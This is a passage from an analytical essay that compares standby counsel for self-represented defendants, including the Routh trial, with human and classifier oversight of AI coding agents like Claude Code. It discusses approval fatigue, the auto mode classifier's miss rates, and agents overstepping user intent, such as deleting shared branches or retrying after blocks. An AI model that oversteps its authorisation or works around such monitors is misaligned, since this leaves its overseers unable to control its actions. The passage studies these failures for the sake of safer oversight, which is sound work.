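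Two other proposals in the review would give a defendant help or treatment before a court finally bars him from representing himself. White and Gutheil would match the help to the difficulty, so a defendant who cannot organise his work might get an administrative assistant, and one who behaves badly around other people might get a coach. Barth thinks a defendant who fails the test should be able to have treatment and try again, as defendants do when they are unfit to stand trial. Im and Witherell doubt that medication will often work, because many such defendants have already had the best available drug treatment to make them fit for trial.

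In the 31 articles they reviewed, Im and Witherell found eight recurring factors. Six describe what a person does during a trial:

- working towards a goal
- understanding the legal process and how it applies to the case
- making reasoned choices about the defence
- communicating adequately
- dealing constructively with other people
- controlling emotions and behaviour in court

The other two are having a rational reason for wanting to go without a lawyer and being able to work with standby counsel.

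Im and Witherell used these eight factors to build a standard modelled on *Dusky*. The defendant would need enough present ability to carry out trial tasks with a reasonable degree of rational understanding, as well as a rational and factual understanding of the proceedings. He would also need to have a rational basis for his request and be willing to accept standby counsel. Im and Witherell do not claim that the factors settle hard cases, and they leave open whether a defendant needs all eight or only some.

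Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the requirement of a rational reason with two invented defendants. A man accused of stalking wants to question the woman himself because he is sure this will prove that she loves him. A woman with schizophrenia, on trial for prostitution for the third time, wants to represent herself because her earlier lawyers did not return her calls and one missed a court date. Kaufman and colleagues would refuse the man, whose delusion would shape every question he asked, and allow the woman. But a rational reason can tell the judge very little about skill, since the woman may be right about her lawyers and still be unable to cross-examine a police officer.

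Im and Witherell also concede that it is hard to judge whether a defendant can conduct a trial until he tries. By then the judge may have to declare a mistrial or hand the case to a lawyer who has not prepared. Scalia and Souter had disagreed on this point at the *Edwards* hearing, and 15 years of articles had not resolved it. The review's partial answer is to ask the defendant's current lawyer, who has seen him think, speak and control himself over weeks or months. This evidence is useful, but the lawyer has seen the defendant only as a client and may be the person he is trying to dismiss.

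Some experts in the 2011 survey suggested a more direct method, a short mock trial in front of the judge. Kaufman and colleagues objected that courts are already overloaded. No court could put a defendant through hundreds of practice trials, the way a company can test an AI agent hundreds of times on a copy of its database.

### How self-represented defendants fare

The best-known evidence on how self-represented defendants fare is a 2007 study by Erica Hashimoto, which Breyer cited in *Edwards*. In it, self-represented felony defendants in state courts seemed to do no worse than those with lawyers. Hashimoto also used competency evaluations to estimate how many self-represented defendants were mentally ill in a federal sample of more than 200. According to Berger, Hashimoto reasoned that federal judges order an evaluation in most cases where a defendant shows any sign of mental illness,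 so most defendants who were never evaluated probably showed none.

That inference depends on judges and prosecutors acting on the signs. In a case the Eleventh Circuit described in December 2025, two brothers refused to speak to a public defender and filed a motion to dismiss the charges. The trial judge noted the motion's "bizarre contents" and told the government to say whether it would seek psychiatric or psychological examinations. The government said it was not seeking competency evaluations at that time. The judge appointed standby counsel and questioned the brothers again about their choice to represent themselves. One case doesn't refute a statistical pattern, but defendants like these would be counted as apparently healthy under Hashimoto's method.

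Her acquittal rates also don't show how gray-area defendants fare, because they average over everyone who went without a lawyer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people represent themselves and 20 of them are severely ill. If 12 of the 80 healthy defendants win and all 20 ill ones lose, the overall acquittal rate is 12%, which could still be higher than the rate for defendants with lawyers. The study also appeared a year before *Edwards*, so it cannot show whether a higher standard improves results.

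Judges are more pessimistic. In an American Bar Association survey of 986 state court judges, cited by Im and Witherell, 62% thought self-representation made outcomes worse. The most common reasons they gave were failure to present necessary evidence (94%), procedural errors (89%) and ineffective questioning of witnesses (85%). Some also said judges compromised their impartiality when they stepped in to prevent an injustice. The survey collected opinions and did not compare similar cases. Im and Witherell also do not separate criminal cases from civil ones, where many people represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer, so the figures are weak evidence about felony trials.

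### United States v. Routh

In 2025, a federal judge in Florida had to decide whether Ryan Routh could represent himself on a charge of trying to assassinate Donald Trump. Prosecutors said that in September 2024, at Trump's golf course in West Palm Beach, he had aimed a rifle through the shrubbery. A Secret Service agent saw him and fired, and Routh ran away without shooting. He faced life in prison.

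At a hearing on July 10, 2025, Judge Aileen Cannon asked Routh whether he understood that self-representation was "almost always a bad idea". Routh, who was 59 and had two years of college, said he did. When she asked whether he understood the rules of evidence and federal criminal procedure, he replied, "I have a book." Fischer (2025) reported in *Man charged with attempting to assassinate Trump wants to represent himself* that Cannon also told him she did not intend to delay the trial, set for September 8.

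His federal public defenders then tried to leave the case altogether. In their *Motion for Termination of Appointment of Counsel* (2025), they reported that Routh had refused six attempts to meet him, the last after one of them travelled to the detention centre in Miami. They accepted that he had a right to represent himself, but argued that they could not serve even as standby counsel for a man who would not speak to them. They asked the judge to appoint a different lawyer if she wanted standby counsel.

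Cannon held a second hearing on July 24. Routh complained that his lawyers ignored his questions and suggestions about strategy, and said he thought they were afraid of him. He also called them very diligent and apologised to one of them in court. The judge told him again that representing himself would be unwise, then allowed it. She kept the public defenders as standby counsel. The prosecutors had wanted this, arguing that these lawyers already knew the case and that replacing them would delay the trial, according to WPTV's local television report *Ryan Routh will be allowed to represent himself in Trump attempted assassination*.

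For her decision she used a test with eight factors, which WPTV's *Why was Ryan Routh allowed to defend himself during Trump attempted assassination* (2025) listed:

| Factor | What it helps a judge to assess |
|---|---|
| Age, health and education | Whether he can understand the choice |
| Contact with lawyers before trial | Whether he has had advice |
| Knowledge of the charges, possible defences and penalties | Whether he knows what is at stake |
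| Understanding of evidence, procedure and courtroom behaviour | Whether he knows the difficulties, and partly whether he can cope with them |
| Experience of criminal trials | The same |
| Standby counsel, and how far they helped | Whether he will have help |
| Mistreatment or coercion | Whether the choice is free |
| Any attempt to manipulate the trial | Whether the request is genuine |

Most of these factors concern the decision to go without a lawyer, and so does Cannon's finding about Routh. A forensic evaluation had found that he had mixed personality features, and she concluded that they did not prevent him from giving up his lawyers knowingly and voluntarily. *Edwards* would probably not have given her grounds to deny his request to represent himself, because it applies only to severe mental illness.

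The judge required Routh to follow the same rules of evidence and procedure as a lawyer. She also warned that she could end his self-representation for "vexatious, obstructionist, or obstreperous behavior", according to her order as quoted in Blaze Media's *Suspected would-be presidential assassin Ryan Routh will represent himself at federal trial* (2025).

At trial, Judge Cannon stopped Routh's opening statement after less than ten minutes. WPTV reported that he had ignored her warnings and started to talk about Adolf Hitler and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. She also excluded dozens of his exhibits as irrelevant and submitted too late, including haikus, shelves he had built, a letter to the leaders of North Korea and his application to become an Eagle Scout. Michigan Public's *Man charged with attempted assassination of Trump rests own case* (2025) described how she repeatedly interrupted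 his questions to witnesses and warned him to follow the rules.

The prosecution called 38 witnesses over seven days. Routh called a firearms expert and two character witnesses, who testified for about three hours in total, and chose not to testify himself. In his closing argument he told the jury that he had not intended to kill anyone, and that he could have shot Trump or the agent if he had wanted to. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ryan Routh is found guilty of trying to assassinate Trump* (2025), the jury took two hours to convict him on all five counts. As the jurors left, he tried to stab himself in the neck with a pen.

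Routh's closing argument was easy to follow, and it gave the jury a reason to doubt his intent. He was much worse at finding admissible evidence to support it. A pretrial test that covered only whether he could speak coherently might have missed this weakness. Still, the verdict is poor evidence that he lost because he had no lawyer. A skilled lawyer might also have lost, because the agent had testified that Routh aimed the rifle at him.

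Routh filed a motion asking for a lawyer for his sentencing and offering himself in a prisoner swap. Cannon called it a "disrespectful charade" but granted the request for a lawyer because she wanted to err on the side of legal representation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Man who tried to shoot Trump at a Florida golf course* reported that his new lawyer, Martin Roth, asked for 20 years plus a mandatory seven for a gun offence. Roth argued that "at the moment of truth" Routh had chosen not to pull the trigger, much as Routh had told the jury. In February 2026 Cannon sentenced him to life without parole, plus the seven years.

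Roth then called the decision to let Routh represent himself at trial "disastrous", according to Tampa Free Press' *Ryan Routh Vows Appeal After Getting Life Sentence In Florida*. He filed a notice of appeal on February 13, and Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Ryan Routh's Lawyers Must File First Appeal Argument* (2026) gave September 15 as the deadline for the first written argument. Under *Faretta*, the appeal cannot succeed merely because Routh defended himself badly. An argument that *Edwards* required Cannon to refuse him would resemble Kirsch's, which failed in the Ninth Circuit, although that court's rulings do not bind the Eleventh.

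### What standby counsel may do

The *Faretta* majority allowed a judge to appoint standby counsel even if the defendant objects, but said little about what such a lawyer may do. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that question in *McKaskle v. Wiggins* (1984). Carl Wiggins had represented himself at a robbery trial in Texas, with two standby lawyers whom he alternately rejected and relied on. One morning he asked the judge to wait until one of them arrived, then asked that they not assist or interrupt him. Soon afterwards he stopped cross-examining a witness to consult one of them. After his conviction he complained that they had interfered with his defence.

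An appeals court agreed with Wiggins and ruled that standby counsel must be "seen, but not heard". The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion set two limits on help the defendant has not asked for. The defendant must keep actual control of the case he presents to the jury, and the lawyer must not destroy the jury's impression that the defendant is representing himself. When the jury is out of the room, only the first limit applies.

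| What standby counsel might do without the defendant's consent | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Explain courtroom procedure, or help him introduce evidence he clearly wants to use | Yes, even in front of the jury |
| Disagree with him before the judge while the jury is out | Yes, if he can speak freely and wins disputes over matters a lawyer would normally decide |
| Interrupt often or at length in front of the jury | No, if it seriously undermines the impression that he represents himself |
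| Make important tactical decisions or control the questioning of witnesses | No |
| Take over the defence | Only if the judge ends his self-representation |

Wiggins once tried to introduce a document without first establishing what it was. At the judge's suggestion, a standby lawyer asked the witness the necessary questions, and Wiggins then continued. O'Connor saw nothing wrong with this, because the lawyer was helping him do something he had already decided to do. She wrote in her opinion, available on FindLaw, that such help relieves the judge of having to explain basic rules. It also helps the judge stay neutral, which was one of the concerns in the American Bar Association survey.

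A defendant who represents himself may agree to let standby lawyers take a larger part in the trial. Wiggins let one of his lawyers question a witness, then tried to take over halfway through, and the lawyer swore and told him to sit down. The Supreme Court majority regretted the incident but blamed it on Wiggins' indecision. A judge does not have to allow this kind of shared defence.

Some judges want standby counsel to do less than *McKaskle* permits. In his *Order Clarifying Role of Standby Counsel* (2025), Judge William Griesbach of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin told standby lawyer Thomas Hayes to stay silent unless the judge or the defendant, Ricky Chambers, asked him to speak. Chambers faced fentanyl charges and did not want Hayes there. Hayes also had to be ready to run the defence if Chambers behaved so badly that Griesbach removed him from the courtroom,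 so Griesbach told the prosecutors to inform Hayes of the evidence they planned to use. He did not expect Hayes to prepare as fully as a lawyer who had the case from the start, only to take over "to the extent he is able".

Lawyers also disagree about whom standby counsel serves. Griesbach treated Hayes as working for the court, so Chambers' refusal to cooperate was no obstacle. The Federal Public Defender in Routh's case relied on Florida's professional rules, under which standby counsel owes the defendant the ordinary duties of a lawyer, including communication. The defender's office argued that Routh's refusal to speak to his lawyers made those duties impossible to fulfil. In March 2026, two other public defenders told the Supreme Court that it had never set minimum requirements for standby representation (Conway and Gantt, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

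Routh's former lawyers sat in court throughout his trial, despite their objections. They were trained to recognize improper questions and object to them. They had also been on the case long enough to know the evidence, which is why the prosecutors wanted to keep them. If Cannon had ended Routh's self-representation, they could have taken over the trial far sooner than new lawyers could.

Standby counsel needs the judge's permission to take over. During closing arguments Routh asked for his public defender back, and Cannon refused, WPTV reported. Even if she had agreed, the lawyer could not have called witnesses Routh had failed to call or repeated his cross-examinations unless the court reopened the evidence. Standby counsel can prevent some damage, but only if someone asks for help or the judge steps in early enough.

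This may explain why 60.3% of the experts surveyed by Kaufman and colleagues wanted standby counsel for every self-represented defendant, while 83.8% said that having standby counsel should not lower the level of competence the defendant needs. A confused defendant may not know when to ask for help, and a lawyer under instructions like Hayes' would have to sit and watch until the judge intervened.

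## Claude Code: human approval compared with an automatic check

A person who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them may prevent as little harm as a standby lawyer who must stay silent. Anthropic has studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, and tested both people and an automatic check on the same dangerous commands.

Claude Code works on a programmer's files and can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, such as one to delete a folder. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* explains that in Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network, so that the programmer can approve or refuse them. Programmers who tire of these prompts can tell the agent not to ask again about a type of command, write an "allow rule" that approves certain commands in advance, or switch to bypassPermissions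 mode, which turns off nearly all the prompts.

### Who stops approving

Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. This rose to more than 40% of sessions by the time users had completed 750.

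Trust probably explains only part of this increase. Manual approval was the default at the time, so new users started with it and changed the setting once they found it. The data also covered only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user and may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of continuous work) compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had shifted to letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong. That may be a good way to keep a project on course, but it gives less protection against a destructive command, which may finish before anyone reacts. The most common reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply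 missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, so these frequencies are weak evidence that it asks for help when it needs it.

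When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions from the logs and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

Anthropic inferred that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, partly from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is good evidence that the agent had become more capable, but weaker evidence that it could work unsupervised, because the remaining interventions may have prevented the worst mistakes.

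By the summer of 2026, many users had given up much of their supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 62% of users had used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions. Almost half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were broader than they looked. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs.

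### Approval fatigue

Users who do keep the prompts approve 97% of them. Other evidence suggests that many people stop reading the prompts, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If 99 commands in 100 were safe, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99% of them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Reading the finished code may not reveal that an agent deleted a file or leaked a password.

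Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

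*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people also approve repeatedly because they have to deliver work on time. A long run of approvals may therefore only show that people were in a hurry, so a company should be careful about treating it as proof that an agent is ready for more freedom.

Sometimes reading the approval prompt would not have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves every command in the script.

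### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions before they run. This is still supervised operation by the definition used here, with the classifier as the overseer. A session in bypassPermissions mode is largely unsupervised.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the classifier reviews. Claude can read and search files without review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code and can inspect or undo a change. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites.

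The review has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes or no, and blocks when in doubt. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reasons about each flagged action before deciding, which reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked. On a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, while the two stages together missed 17%.

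The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work on the code. The agent may start deleting branches on a server that colleagues share, although the programmer meant only the copies on her own machine. Anthropic designed the classifier to block this because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.

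Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved this second judgement. The classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. It mainly compared auto mode with turning off the prompts.

Auto mode changes how the agent behaves as well as how its actions are reviewed. According to the documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. In February, Anthropic described stops initiated by the agent as an important form of oversight. A user who switches to auto mode therefore gives up most approval prompts and probably some of the agent's requests for help.

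Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional research preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the product on November 12, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripted sessions still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent replaces the user when Codex tries to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works.

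### The trial with 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study, rather than on their own projects. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied.

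Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed. Auto mode reviewed the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

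| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how useful people would be as a second check. In this trial, testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%. The commands they caught were mostly ones auto mode also caught. If both had to approve every command, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone.

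Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is the trial's best evidence of approval fatigue, since a lack of skill alone would have made them about equally bad throughout.

With more than a thousand testers, chance cannot explain a gap this large, but the same gap may not exist in ordinary work. The testers had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a programmer whose own database is at risk. They may also have had less relevant experience than typical users. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while its chart caption calls them developers.

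The planted commands may also have made the classifier look better than it is. They were clearly dangerous and replaced the text of a prompt about something else, so they probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request should catch such commands fairly easily. In the 52 real cases, the dangerous action was usually an attempt to solve the user's problem, and auto mode caught 83% rather than 89%, but 52 cases are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

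Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers leave the agent running for longer. But some of the evidence came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which tested the classifier with deliberately difficult cases, including a set that Anthropic never saw. The miss rate across Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode protects against malicious instructions.

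People do much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

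Yan's participants saw each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a programmer often sees a raw command. They also made only 18 decisions, too few for the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50. The two studies used different people and actions, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed, but 13.6% should not be taken as the general human catch rate.

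### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, might rate 7 out of 10 for severity. An action at least this harmful that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

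These were real projects, so the users had a stake in them. But the users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions contain more opportunities to damage a live system, and could show more serious harm even if the two kinds of review were equally good.

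A second difficulty is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and most sessions are never flagged. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look safer than it was. The comparison supports the trial's result, but a company could not use it to estimate how much harm it would avoid by changing modes.

An independent test had far less favourable results for auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but often vague limits. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job for a certain ticket, but other people have jobs with similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted, a miss rate of 81%.

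Just under half of those misses were file edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not review. It missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues did not think this contradicted Anthropic's figures, because they had deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic had collected accidents from ordinary work. They also tested a version from before April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment it is protecting. The test is still a useful warning that an overseer's catch rate varies with the kind of work.

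The text of a command may not reveal its effect. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the same short command in two projects. The command deletes the temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in the other, because the projects define the cleaning step differently. Neither a person nor a classifier could tell from the command alone which would happen.

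Wu, Chen and their co-authors therefore built Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A reviewing model receives a report of what the command changed, and the system then keeps or undoes the result. In a test of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, including auto mode. The shop's engineer did something similar when she tried the agent's change on a spare copy of the data. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so it cannot undo a sent email, for example.

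### Two thresholds

From these measurements, we can calculate how much lower the standard for a supervised agent can be. Suppose a share *q* of the actions an agent proposes are dangerous, and the overseer catches a share *d* of those dangerous actions. These extend *p* and *c* from the shop's database changes to any kind of dangerous action. Let *t* be the largest share of dangerous actions the user can tolerate taking effect.

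Without an overseer, every dangerous action takes effect. The agent is therefore fit for unsupervised operation only if

*q* ≤ *t*.

With an overseer, only *q*(1 − *d*) gets through, so the agent is fit for supervised operation if *q*(1 − *d*) ≤ *t*, which is the same as

*q* ≤ *t*/(1 − *d*).

For the testers in Anthropic's trial, *d* was 0.136, so the supervised limit is *t*/0.864, or about 1.16*t*. For auto mode, *d* was 0.89, so the limit is *t*/0.11, or about 9*t*. Compared with an agent that works alone, an agent may propose only 16% more dangerous actions under the average tester's supervision, and about nine times as many under auto mode.

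Suppose the shop can tolerate one destructive action in 10,000, and its agent proposes four. The agent is not fit to work alone or under a person like the average tester, who would let about 3.5 of the four through. It is fit to work with a classifier that catches 89%, because fewer than 0.5 of the four would get through on average.

The other tests give very different limits.

| Overseer and test | Catch rate *d* | Highest acceptable *q* |
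|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 1.05*t* |
| Anthropic's testers, whole trial | 13.6% | 1.16*t* |
| Auto mode, vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 19% | 1.23*t* |
| People supervising a simulated assistant (Yan) | 59.6% | 2.5*t* |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases | 83% | 5.9*t* |
| Auto mode, planted commands in Anthropic's trial | 89% | 9*t* |

In *Edwards*, a lower standard for standing trial made sense because a lawyer would conduct the defence. Supervision can similarly justify a lower standard for an agent, but only to the extent that the overseer catches errors. Requiring a "human in the loop" before an agent may touch live data is not enough to determine how much lower the standard can be. If the human approves nearly everything, the agent has to be almost as safe as one that works alone.

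A company can also use the formula to interpret an agent's record. If the overseer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, 86.4% of the harm the agent would do alone still gets through, so removing the overseer would change little. If the overseer catches 89%, removing it would increase the harm about ninefold. Counting the actions the overseer stopped therefore matters most when it catches a large share of the dangerous ones.

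The calculation assumes that the catch rate from the test applies to the agent's real mistakes. The auto mode rows for vague requests and planted commands show how wrong that can be. A shop that usually gives its agent vague instructions should not rely on the 89%. It would do better to plant dangerous database changes among the agent's real proposals, on a spare copy of the data, and count how many its own overseer stops.

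It also assumes that the catch rate stays the same when the agent improves. With human overseers, the rate may well fall, because a person who finds a serious mistake every morning has a reason to keep reading but may stop after a month of finding nothing. Making the agent safer could then make its supervision worse, and the company would overestimate the benefit of keeping a person there.

Another assumption is that supervision leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries something else, which should usually be safer. But if the agent tried an equally dangerous command, and the classifier had an independent 89% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of one getting through would rise from 11% to about 21%.

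The formula treats all dangerous actions as equally bad, but the shop should set a separate *t* for each kind of damage, with a much lower one for harm it cannot repair. Anthropic's February study classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so it may be practical to have a person review those carefully. The shop would also need to measure the overseer's catch rate separately for each kind of damage, since a classifier could be good at stopping deletions but bad at stopping emails to the wrong person.

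Finally, *t* is a rate per action, and agents with fewer interruptions may take many more actions. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If the shop's agent does three times as much work in a week, the same rate produces three times as much damage, so a shop that cares about its total losses would have to lower *t* accordingly. The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms, even though an overseer who blocked every action would be useless despite having a perfect catch rate.

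### When auto mode returns to manual approval

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. The user was by far the weaker reviewer in the trial, but takes over here after the agent has repeatedly tried things that the classifier considered dangerous.

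The reason for this arrangement is that, according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For instance, it may keep blocking uploads to a server because it lacks the information that the company owns the server. The programmer knows this and can approve the upload at once. A person is the better reviewer in that situation, but the worse one if the classifier was right and the person is tired of prompts.

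Users in this position at least have a warning that something may be wrong, which the testers in the trial did not. Yan's study suggests that fewer and better-chosen prompts are not enough alone. For one group of participants, a model handled eight of the 18 actions automatically and left the other ten to them, including all seven that went too far. They still approved those seven 46% of the time, which was no better than the 40% among people who had to decide on every action. The interface did not recommend for or against approval, so a prompt that explained why the model had flagged the action might have worked better.

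If nobody is there to answer, as when a script runs the agent overnight, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work. This is safer than having someone approve the action without paying attention, but the task may remain unfinished.

Claude Code can research a task and propose a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that a single raw command gives the reviewer very little information, while a plan or a display of proposed changes gives much more. This is consistent with the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, in which developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review.

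The 39% still doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because a user who refuses a plan in Claude Code, by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, may only prefer a different design. In the survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People may be good at noticing when an agent is about to do the wrong task, but much worse at noticing when one of its commands would cause damage while carrying out the right one.

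A user can already divide the work this way by approving Claude Code's plan and continuing in auto mode. The user judges the plan while the classifier checks the commands. In the shop example, the engineer would decide whether to merge the two sets of addresses and when to delete the old copy. She would still have to check the deletion herself, since Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even in auto mode.

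## Driverless cars in California: separate permits with and without a driver

In California, a company needs the state's permission to take the driver out of a self-driving car, while Claude Code users decide for themselves how much supervision to give up. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a person in the driver's seat, testing with that seat empty, and deployment, meaning use outside a test programme. Autonomous driving on public roads is illegal without a permit, whereas under *Faretta* a defendant may go without a lawyer unless the judge has grounds to refuse.

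### Who takes over at each level

The DMV uses the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. They run from 0 to 5. From level 2 up, the car can steer, brake and accelerate. The levels differ mainly in who watches the road and who takes over when the system can't continue.

| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, immediately and perhaps without warning |
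| 3 | The system, in certain conditions | A person in the driver's seat, when the car asks |
| 4 | The system, in certain conditions | The car, which must reach a safe stop by itself |
| 5 | The system, in all conditions | The car |

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* calls the person at level 3 a "fallback-ready user". He must be able to drive and must respond when the car signals him to take over or has obviously failed. For example, he might be reading on the motorway when the car reaches roadworks it can't handle and sounds an alert. This works only if he is awake and has time to understand the traffic before he takes the wheel.

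At level 4 the car must operate without relying on a human driver. If it cannot finish the trip, it must reach a *minimal risk condition*, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, a car with a failing sensor might pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights.

The definition does not specify where the car may stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote that he had been pushing for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE's version. He writes that a car is arguably only at level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not. If its driver's seat is empty, such a car also lacks the person level 3 depends on.

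### What a company has to show

To test with a driver, a company must first try its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use. It needs $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. Its test drivers must have completed the company's training, have a nearly clean driving record and be able to take control immediately. The company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

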